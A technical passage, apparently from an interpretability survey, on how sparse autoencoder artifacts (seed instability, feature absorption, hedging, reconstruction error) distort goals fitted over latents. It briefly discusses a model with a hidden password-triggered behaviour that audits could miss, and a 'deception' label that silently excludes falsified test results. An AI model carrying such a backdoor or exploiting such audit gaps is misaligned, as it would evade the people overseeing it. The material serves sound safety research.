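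Simulations give some reason to treat agreement between runs as evidence that a dictionary has recovered the true features. Choi and colleagues generated artificial activations from known features in 16 ways, varying the number of features and how unevenly they occurred. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well the dictionaries recovered the known features. But these features were random directions that occurred independently, so the simulations left out families of related concepts, such as a colour and a shape that often occur together.

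When concepts are related, SAEs trained from different seeds can all learn the same wrong features. In the example of coloured shapes, an SAE limited to one latent per object will learn the nine combinations of colour and shape whatever its seed, because a "blue square" latent reconstructs a blue square better than a "blue" latent does. It would do so even if the network represented colour and shape separately.

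TopK dictionaries are more stable when they allow fewer active latents. In the GPT-2 comparison, cutting the number from 80 to 32 more than halved the share of unstable latents, and Lim and colleagues found only 3 per cent of latents stable when they allowed 256. But Peng and colleagues found that allowing too few active latents makes an SAE blend a general concept with a specific one. An investigator who tunes the sparsity for maximum agreement between seeds could therefore end up with reproducible latents that combine several of the network's features.

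SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree without being wrong. Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents to represent 80 artificial features. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but only 0.77 to each other. Because each SAE had twice as many latents as it needed, it could represent the same feature well in several ways. A latent in such a dictionary could therefore correspond to something real even if it has no match in another run.

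### Seeds and the terms of a fitted goal

Beigi and colleagues' scorecard for a chat model had 22 terms. If its latents were like a random sample from the GPT-2 dictionary, 11 or 12 would reappear in nearly every run, about two would almost never reappear, and the other eight or so would reappear in some runs but not others. This estimate is rough, because latents that contribute a lot to a reward may be unusually common and therefore unusually stable. An investigator can get a better estimate by retraining the SAE and checking each of the 22 latents.

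Another check takes less compute because it uses only one run. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six properties of each latent, including how often it is active and how close it is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their method ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor, and latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The method gives only a probability, so it is better for choosing which latents to check than for confirming that they are stable.

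Even a stable latent may have a different weight in the reward from one run to the next. Suppose the reward is linear in the activation, with unit direction $u$, and a latent with direction $d$ in the first run has weight $u \cdot d = 0.6$. If its counterpart in the second run has a similarity of 0.7, the counterpart's weight could be as low as −0.15, a slight dislike instead of a liking. At a similarity of 0.95, the lowest possible weight is 0.32. The usual threshold is good enough to decide whether a latent has reappeared, but an investigator who wants to claim that the network likes something should also compare the weights.

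For unstable latents there may be no counterpart to compare. Imagine a plane in activation space in which one run has learned three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has learned directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every direction in one run is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, so none of them match. If $u$ points along 0 degrees, the weights are:

| Run | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
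|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0°: 1 | 120°: −0.5 | 240°: −0.5 |
| Second | 60°: 0.5 | 180°: −1 | 300°: 0.5 |

The first investigator reports one strong like and two mild dislikes, and the second reports one strong dislike and two mild likes, even though the rewards are the same. An activation of length one at 0 degrees gets a value of 1 in both runs, from a single latent in the first and from two latents worth 0.5 each in the second. Both investigators could agree on how much of $u$ lies in the plane and which way that part points. This would give them a reproducible statement about the goal, but it would contain no named terms.

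Unstable latents may matter to a description of the network's goals even though removing them does little damage on average. That average is over ordinary text, and it measures the effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction. A latent contributes $(u \cdot d_i)\,f_i(x)$ to the reward, which can be large even if the latent adds little to the reconstruction. For example, a latent that is active on one input in 10,000 and contributes −20 there changes the average reward by only 0.002, but it may determine what the network does on that input.

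Most unstable latents respond to fragments of spelling, which seem unlikely to matter to a goal, but some of these latents might matter. For example, a model might have learned to change its behaviour when a particular password appears. A latent for that password would be rare and tied to spelling, so it would be easy to dismiss. Removing a random sample of latents and averaging the damage would probably miss its effect. A better test is to collect inputs that activate the latent, remove it, and check whether the network's behaviour on those inputs changes.

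## Absorption and other distortions from the sparsity setting

Limiting the number of active latents can cause errors that recur regardless of the random seed. The best-studied is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because more specific latents already represent that concept. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the example of a latent that seems to mean "starts with L" but does not activate on "lion". A latent for "lion" activates instead, and its decoder direction combines the animal with the letter.

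Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a case from a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. One latent was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the network could identify that word's first letter. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the direction for starting with S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

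Setting the "short" latent to zero made the network much less confident that the word starts with S. When the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The network still used the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had assigned that fact to the "short" latent instead of a latent for words starting with S.

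### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Suppose the network represents "starts with L" by a unit vector $p$ and "lion" by a perpendicular unit vector $q$. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation is $p$ for "lamp" and $p + q$ for "lion". Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct both activations perfectly.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $p$ and $q$ | $p$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ |
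| Active on "lamp" | first latent, at 1 | first latent, at 1 |
| Active on "lion" | both latents, at 1 each | second latent, at 1.41 |
| L1 penalty on "lion" | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption represents "lion" with one active latent instead of two and also lowers the L1 penalty. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption leaves room for another latent to be active, which can improve the reconstruction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily as a dictionary changes from separate latents to full absorption, while reconstruction stays perfect. Gradient-based training can therefore reach absorption in small steps.

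The exchange is the identity that Peng and colleagues used for parent and child features, with $c = -1$. The parent latent's strength becomes $z_p - z_q$, which is zero when both features are equally strong. If their strengths vary, the parent latent may still be weakly active. In a toy model with four known features, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that the parent latent's activation was 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, but zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. The paper calls this partial absorption. It also occurred when the child feature sometimes appeared without its parent, and quadrupling the sparsity penalty in that case reduced the parent latent's activation to zero.

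### Measuring absorption

First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues gave the network prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activation on each new word. They then took four steps for each letter:

1. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction separating words that start with the letter from other words.
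2. They found the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, a classifier that may use only $k$ latents. They increased $k$ as long as the extra latent raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03. If "L" and "l" have separate latents, both therefore count as main latents.
3. They collected the words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents were silent.
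4. They estimated how much each latent contributed to the network's preference for the correct letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent's direction had a similarity above 0.025 to the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe correctly identified as starting with the letter.

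Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher for dictionaries of 65,000 latents than for those of 16,000, and when fewer latents were active. Allowing more active latents did not solve the problem. SAEs with few active latents tended to have first-letter latents that were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while those with many had first-letter latents that missed few words but were active on many wrong ones. No SAE latent classified first letters as well as the linear probe.

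The measured absorption rates are probably underestimates, because the test does not count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the missing part. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the network has by then moved the letter information to another token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version without this limit and extends the test from letters to families of concepts. This version checks whether another latent supplies at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the probe's direction.

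Real absorption is messier than the "lion" example. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. In one SAE, the main latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with the letter. A latent for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of these, but it was also active on "estanding". Almost all of the absorbing latents were active on some inputs that didn't activate the main latent and on some words with the wrong first letter. About half of the tokens that activated them started with a different letter.

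They also found that absorption can be spread over many latents. A typical absorbing latent accounted for about 1 per cent of the main latent's misses, but together these latents accounted for 50 to 71 per cent. To find the exceptions to a general term in a reward, an investigator may therefore have to search the whole dictionary.

### Too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a related distortion caused by the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. When a dictionary is too small to give every feature its own latent, it can reduce the error by mixing correlated features. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for two perpendicular features of length one, "animal" and "dog". Animals other than dogs appear in 30 per cent of inputs and dogs in 10 per cent.

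If the latent's direction is exactly "animal", it misses the "dog" part of every dog, and the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction contains 0.30 parts "dog" for each part "animal" and reduces the error to 0.07. A sparsity penalty does not prevent this blending, because the blended latent is active on the same inputs as a pure "animal" latent. For features that tend not to occur together, the blend contains a negative amount of the second feature.

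Hedging can make a narrow preference look broad. If the network's reward puts a weight of 2 on dogs and 0 on other animals, projecting it onto the blended direction gives a weight of about 0.58. The latent is active on all animals, so an investigator would probably report a mild preference for animals in general.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should lose some of the components that the new latents represent. In Gemma 2 2B, this effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. In one test, they added a single latent, which came to represent stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this component responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in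 such links.

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries and hedging gets worse in smaller ones, so an investigator cannot avoid both by changing the size alone.

### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix features if the wrong number are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed correlated features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures.

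When both had an L0 of 5, the incorrect dictionary reconstructed better than the correct one, which was made of the true features. Their mean squared errors were 2.73 and 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity, and here that comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can reduce the error, so training will move away from it even if it starts there.

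Raising L0 later in training may not correct the errors caused by starting too low. In the same toy model, SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect latents, whereas SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs that latents were mixing features. Latents that contain components of the same features have more similar decoder directions, and in the toy model the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 text classification tasks that used a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the one whose S latent did not activate on "short".

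This is good evidence that a very low L0 causes mixing, but weaker evidence for any particular L0. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0. First-letter latents were most accurate at a much lower L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that it was too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, a reward with 22 terms could include some distorted latents at any L0.

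### When one direction replaces a family

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a sparsity penalty makes one shared direction the lowest-loss way to represent a whole family of concepts. They also call this absorption, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues use the term differently. In *HiPACE*, a single "fruit" latent replaces the separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, the specific latents remained, but the general latent failed to fire on some inputs where it applied.

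They write each child's direction as $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the direction shared by the family, $r_i$ is the child's own direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the child's own part. All these directions are perpendicular and of length one. Suppose $k$ children are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate child latents reconstruct the activation exactly, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ but misses every child's own part, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when

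$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the boundary is 1.0 for two children and 0.625 for five. If only one child is present, the parent latent never gives a lower loss, because both options use one latent and only the parent leaves an error. The calculation therefore favours a "fruit" latent for a list of fruits but an "apple" latent for a sentence about one apple.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared the two losses in simulated data and found that the boundary was within 15 per cent of the predicted value in all 30 settings. Trained TopK SAEs came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, where families had 16 children, the SAEs kept a mixture of parent and child latents.

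In SAEs for Pythia 160M, the balance between parent and child directions followed the order the theory predicted for noun families. On families not used to develop the measure of this balance, the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. The researchers had switched to this measure because scores on their original one depended mostly on family size, but they finalized its definition before testing it on these families.

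A reward fitted over a dictionary with only a "fruit" latent cannot represent a preference for apples over pears, because that preference depends on the directions specific to each fruit, which the latent does not reconstruct.

### Hierarchical dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption because even the smallest of their nested groups of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone. If that group contains "animal" but not "dog", then "animal" must be active on dogs for the group to reconstruct them well. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows with artificial features that an ordinary SAE turned off the parent latent when a child feature was present, while a Matryoshka SAE kept it active.

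But the smallest group is a narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two distortions by changing how much each group's error counts in training. Absorption subtracts some "dog" from what the "animal" latent responds to and hedging adds some, so the effects can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, the effects nearly canceled when the small group's error counted a quarter as much as the full dictionary's.

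On Gemma 2 2B, the best results on several benchmarks came from reducing the weight by about a quarter at each step down in group size. One of those benchmarks, targeted probe perturbation, now looks unreliable. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that its scores can fall as an SAE is trained for longer. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed that a single weight cannot always balance the two distortions for every family.

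*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. It assigns latents to parents and allows a child to be active only when its parent is. If "dog" is a child of "animal", "dog" cannot activate without "animal". Training also moves inactive children to parents that need more of them. Latents at the top of the tree have no parent to restrict them, so a "dog" latent placed there could still absorb part of "animal".

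In tests on GPT-2 Small, tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than ordinary TopK SAEs. They also recovered many more meaningful parent–child pairs. Latents can activate together by accident. For example, one latent for times of day was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Cao, Nhat and colleagues therefore counted a pair as meaningful only if its latents activated together and both decoder directions were among the five closest to a linear probe for the child's concept.

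Tree SAEs have many dead latents, and some of their assigned pairs still fail this test. Small differences between designs may also be noise. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three seeds each, only 7 of 34 benchmark scores reliably distinguished the variants. That audit did not include the absorption score.

Hierarchical designs reduce absorption but have not removed the underlying problem. Matryoshka SAEs replace some of the absorption with hedging, while tree SAEs depend on finding the right tree and leave more of the dictionary unused.

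### Animals except dogs

Suppose a network assigns a value of 2 to every animal. It represents an animal as the sum of an "animal" direction and a direction for its kind. All these directions are perpendicular and have length one. An SAE has an "animal" latent that doesn't activate on dogs and a "dog" latent whose direction combines "animal" and "dog". Every other kind has its own latent, which activates alongside the "animal" latent. An investigator has measured the network's reward for nine kinds of animal, but not for dogs.

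A sparse fit over the latents gives "animal" a weight of 2 and every other latent a weight of 0. The "dog" latent gets no weight because it was never active in the data, so the fitted reward for a dog is 0. The fitted goal is effectively "animals except dogs", although the network has no such exception.

The investigator could instead fit a reward direction $u$ to the activations and set each latent's weight to $u \cdot d_i$. With a slight L2 penalty, $u$ has a component of about 1.8 along "animal" and 0.2 along each of the nine observed kinds. The "dog" latent's direction also has a component along "animal", so the latent gets a weight of about 1.27 even though the data include no dogs.

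| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" latent | 1 | 0 |
| "Cat" latent | 1 | 0 |
| "Dog" latent | 0 | 1.41 |
| Reward from the sparse fit | 2 | 0 |
| Reward from $u \cdot d_i$ | 2 | 1.8 |
| Network's actual reward | 2 | 2 |

The small remaining error arises because the data cannot fully distinguish a liking for animals in general from nine separate likings for particular kinds. Absorption does not cause this error, which would shrink if the data covered more kinds.

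Projection corrects the prediction, but the list of terms can still mislead. It contains "animal" at 1.8 and "dog" at 1.27. A reader who assumes that both latents are active on dogs would add their contributions, get 3.6, and wrongly conclude that the network prefers dogs to cats.

Absorption is a worse problem for a fitted goal than feature splitting. If "animal" had split into a latent for each kind, the sparse fit would list nine kinds, and a reader could notice that dogs were missing. With absorption, the fit lists only "animal", which looks complete. The label is based on texts that activate the latent, all of which are about animals. The latent doesn't activate on the texts about dogs, so the labeller never sees the exception.

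Testing the label on new texts might not reveal the exception either. If dogs make up 5 per cent of animals in the test data, a random sample of 20 animal texts has a 36 per cent chance of containing no dogs. If the sample contains one dog, the latent misses one text in 20, which looks like noise.

The same could happen with a term labelled "deception" that has a large negative weight. The latent might not activate on falsified test results because a latent for test results has absorbed that part of the concept. If the preference data contained no falsified results, a sparse fit would predict that the network is indifferent to them, while a safety team reading the label would assume the term covered them.

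## What the dictionary leaves out: reconstruction error

Splitting, seed dependence and absorption concern how an SAE divides the part of an activation that it reproduces. Every SAE also leaves out part of the activation. If the network's goal depends on the omitted part, a reward over the latents cannot fully describe the goal.

The usual measure of what is missing is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

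$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the SAE reproduces every activation exactly, and an FVU of 1 means it does no better than giving the average activation for every input. The FVU can be very consistent between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports it for eight runs on each of two layers, with a range of 11.28 to 11.31 per cent at one layer and 15.43 to 15.59 per cent at the other.

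### Variance and prediction

A reconstruction can have a low FVU and still impair the network's predictions. To test for this, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much the next-token prediction loss rises. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2, uses this increase as its main measure and FVU as a secondary one.

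Many papers convert the increase into a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with reconstruction} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with activation set to zero} - \text{original loss}}$$

A score above 90 per cent can hide a large drop in performance, because the score is measured against the damage done by setting the activation to zero, which usually wrecks the network. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.5, and zeros raise it to 12. The SAE then recovers 95 per cent of the loss, but the increase of 0.5 means the network typically gives the correct next token only about 61 per cent of the probability it gave before. The score also depends on what replaces the activation in the comparison. If the experimenter uses the average activation instead of zeros and the loss rises only to 7, the same SAE scores 90 per cent.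 Shi and colleagues note that both versions are in use and that their scores are not comparable.

We can also learn little about the latents from loss recovered. When Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was between 98.2 and 99.7 per cent whether they used 5 million tokens or 500 million, but far fewer latents matched the reference dictionary after the shorter training. These SAEs had roughly 1,000 to 2,000 latents active at once, nearly as many as the activation has dimensions, which makes accurate reconstruction much easier.

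The loss can even fall while the reconstruction gets worse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that discards parts of the activation that don't help predict the next token. With 64 active latents, its reconstruction error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE, and it changed the network's output probabilities more than four times as much. But the changes tended to raise the probability of the correct token, so the loss went down. Someone describing the network's goal needs to know how the network itself responds, and an SAE that improves the network's predictions could remove the quantity they are looking for.

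Variance is an imperfect guide to importance for the same reason. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment on a proprietary language model, in which the experimenters split each concept's vector into two parts. The smaller part, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, came from directions to which the model's outputs are sensitive. When the experimenters swapped this part for the same part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. An SAE could miss all of such a component and still have a low FVU, though the experiment did not test whether real SAEs do.

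### One dominant direction

FVU can also be misleadingly low. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values on a few tokens, and these massive activations put most of the variance along one direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction has a low FVU almost regardless of what else it misses. If the direction holds 99 per cent of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly but misses 20 per cent of the remaining variance has an FVU of 0.2 per cent.

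Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents missed 12 to 33 per cent of that remaining variance. These figures are probably better than total variance explained for judging a fitted goal, because much of the dominant direction's variance comes from a mechanism for directing attention and has little to do with the content of the text.

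This affects some public SAEs much more than others. The error outside the dominant direction is close to the reported FVU for the original Gemma Scope, typically about twice the reported FVU for its successor, Gemma Scope 2, and typically about 99 times the reported FVU for Qwen Scope. For Qwen Scope, removing the 0.8 per cent of activations with extreme lengths nearly eliminated the gap at the layers Delisle and Tan checked.

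Massive activations also make some of the named terms unstable. Many combinations of latents can reproduce the dominant direction, so SAEs trained from different seeds use different combinations. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed prediction had no match in another run. An investigator who keeps only the most influential latents as reward terms could therefore be keeping the least reproducible part of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that had a match to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. It also reduced the remaining error in every model, by 0.8 to 33.9 per cent.

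### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that much of the reconstruction error is systematic. It could therefore bias a fitted goal, whereas random noise would only blur it. They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted linear functions that predict the error from the activation, and tested them on new activations. In their summary, about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its length are predictable. Across SAEs, the functions explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its entries, and 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in its squared length.

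If an SAE reconstructs some inputs badly, an investigator who switches to a larger one should expect it to reconstruct those inputs badly too. In Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well.

Nor does the error seem to vanish as dictionaries grow. For SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

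$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. The curve gives an FVU of 31 per cent for 16,384 latents, 25 per cent for 131,072 and 22 per cent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 per cent. The floor is an extrapolation, and a different sparsity or a different kind of SAE might have a lower one.

To find out what the error consists of, Engels and colleagues split it into the part that their linear function predicts (linear error) and the rest (nonlinear error). They proposed three sources. The dictionary may have no room for some features, as the novel latents found by stitching show. Some of the activation may be dense, meaning that it is not a sum of a few directions at all. And the SAE may introduce errors of its own by getting the directions or strengths of its latents slightly wrong. They suggest that linear error comes mostly from missing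 features and dense structure, and nonlinear error mostly from the SAE itself. (Concepts that trace a curve through activation space, instead of lying along one direction, may be a further source.)

Several results fit this account. In the middle layers of Gemma, linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the new SAEs left 54 per cent of the linear error and 59 per cent of the nonlinear error unexplained, and latents from the linear error were about five percentage points easier to interpret. These small differences support the distinction but do not show that each part has a single cause. Searching for a better combination of latents on each input reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a poor choice of active latents does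 not seem to explain the nonlinear error.

SAEs trained on a narrower domain provide further evidence that dictionaries run out of capacity. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope's and left less linear error. A specialised dictionary may therefore be better for describing a model's medical preferences, but it would be a poor basis for claims about the model's goals in general.

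### Errors compared with random changes

An experiment on GPT-2 Small in early 2024 suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The result held at every layer, and the SAE's tendency to shrink activations did not explain it.

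Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap but objected to the comparison with completely random directions. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to a completely random push. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved activations along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same pattern of variation. Most of the gap disappeared, although its size still depended on the layer.

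SAE errors thus lie partly in directions that the network uses, though they are not especially destructive for their size. Lee and Heimersheim found them about as disruptive as ordinary differences between activations. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues found that in Gemma the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. We should therefore expect the error to contain some of what a network values.

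### How far off the fitted values can be

If a reward is linear in the activation, with unit direction $u$, its values under dictionaries A and B differ by $u \cdot (e_B - e_A)$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the reconstruction errors. The size of this difference is at most the sum of the two errors' lengths.

Suppose activations have mean zero and length 10, and each dictionary leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained. The typical error then has length $\sqrt{0.2} \times 10 \approx 4.5$. In the worst case, $u$ points along the error, so each dictionary's value is wrong by about 4.5. If the rest of the activation is perpendicular to $u$, the error contains the entire reward, and the dictionary gives a value of zero. Two dictionaries whose errors point in opposite directions could give values that differ by about 8.9.

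The error is much smaller when $u$ is chosen at random. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, the dot product of a random unit vector with a given vector is typically about the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{2304} = 48$ in size. The reward is then about $10/48 \approx 0.21$ in size, and its error is about $4.5/48 \approx 0.09$. Rewards computed from two dictionaries with unrelated errors would differ by about 0.13. The error is still about 45 per cent as large as the reward, because an FVU of 20 per cent is a ratio of squared lengths and $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$.

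A network's actual goal need not resemble either case, so it is better to measure the error along $u$ directly:

$$\text{FVU}_u = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(u \cdot e)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(u \cdot x)}$$

The ordinary FVU is an average of this quantity over directions, weighted by how much the activations vary along each. If a direction holds 1 per cent of the variance, an SAE can miss it entirely, losing any reward along it, and add only one percentage point to its overall FVU. The extra term in Beigi and colleagues' SAE loss targets the error along $u$, which is more useful for preserving the reward than reducing the error in general.

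Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models (networks trained to score answers as people would), writes the score as an approximate sum over latents and leaves out the reconstruction error. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, measured how the score changed when they replaced the activations of reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B with reconstructions. It moved by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the first ten layers, and by erratic amounts in later ones. Part of this shift arose because the SAEs came from the original language model and not from the reward models.

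Comparing two dictionaries can't replace measuring $\text{FVU}_u$, because their difference depends on $e_B - e_A$, where anything both leave out cancels. Dictionaries of similar size trained on similar text will probably lack room for many of the same rare features. Their estimates of a reward's values could therefore be close to each other and both be wrong.

### When the missing part is what the network values

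Large dictionaries omit some of the information in a network. O'Neill and colleagues cite Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs when asked, although its dictionary of 34 million latents had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

Suppose a chat model gives a reward of 2 to answers whose sources are genuine and 0 to answers whose sources are invented. The SAE's reconstruction loses this distinction entirely, but the SAE has a latent for formal tone. Half of the answers in the data are formal. Of these, 80 per cent have genuine sources, compared with 20 per cent of the informal ones. A least-squares fit of reward on formal tone has a weight of 1.2 and a constant of 0.4.

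| Answer | Network's reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, genuine sources | 2 | 1.6 |
| Formal, invented sources | 0 | 1.6 |
| Informal, genuine sources | 2 | 0.4 |
| Informal, invented sources | 0 | 0.4 |

An investigator would report that the model prefers formal writing, although tone doesn't affect its choices. Nothing inside the dictionary would reveal the mistake. The latent could be stable across seeds and accurately labeled, and its weight would be clearly different from zero. The fit would be as good on new answers of the same kind as on the old ones. It would miss some of the model's choices, but those misses would look like the noise that the Bradley–Terry model allows for. Retraining the dictionary would give the same result if the new one also lacked the distinction.

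Fitting a reward to the raw activations would expose the problem, because it would predict the choices much better than a reward fitted to the latents. *SparseRM* (2025) gives some reason to expect such gaps. It reports limited performance when predicting human preferences from the activations of selected latents, and attributes this to the small number of latents active on each input. But it used only the most relevant latents, so the full dictionary may have contained more of the missing information.

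Projection handles the omission better than fitting. If the directions for formal tone and genuine sources are perpendicular, the formal latent gets a weight of $u \cdot d_i = 0$. The resulting list is incomplete, but it doesn't include a preference the model lacks. The missing reward is in $u \cdot e$, which the investigator can measure.

How much an omission matters depends on how the fitted goal is used. "Likes formal writing" would often predict ordinary behaviour correctly, because formal answers usually do have genuine sources. The goal becomes dangerous if someone trains another system to maximise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 result about rewards that omit relevant features covers this situation. In their setting, the harm arises because limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes a person values.

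For example, suppose a system divides 10 units of effort between polishing its tone and checking its sources. The full value of an answer is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts of effort, but the fitted goal includes only tone.

| Effort on tone | Effort on sources | Fitted goal | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

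The last step improves the fitted goal by only 0.10 but lowers the full value by 4.50. Because the fitted goal gives sources no value, the system keeps shifting effort away from them for ever smaller gains in tone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting the person revise the reward during optimisation can lead to better outcomes, but the person can add the missing attribute only if they know what it is.

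### Giving the error its own term

Keeping $u \cdot e(x)$ in the reward as an extra term would make two investigators always agree on the reward's value, but nobody can name that term. With the random direction above, it would typically contribute 0.09 to a reward of about 0.21, and it could easily be the largest term. The exact total is also no evidence for the other terms, because it would be exact even with a dictionary of random directions.

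Researchers who trace how latents influence one another already add error nodes, which carry whatever the latents fail to reproduce. Shi and colleagues report that in one such study, removing the error nodes between layers severely disrupted the model. In another, on an 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the weighted influence from input to output passed through error nodes. A goal with a large error term would likewise be accurate as a calculation but only partly explained.

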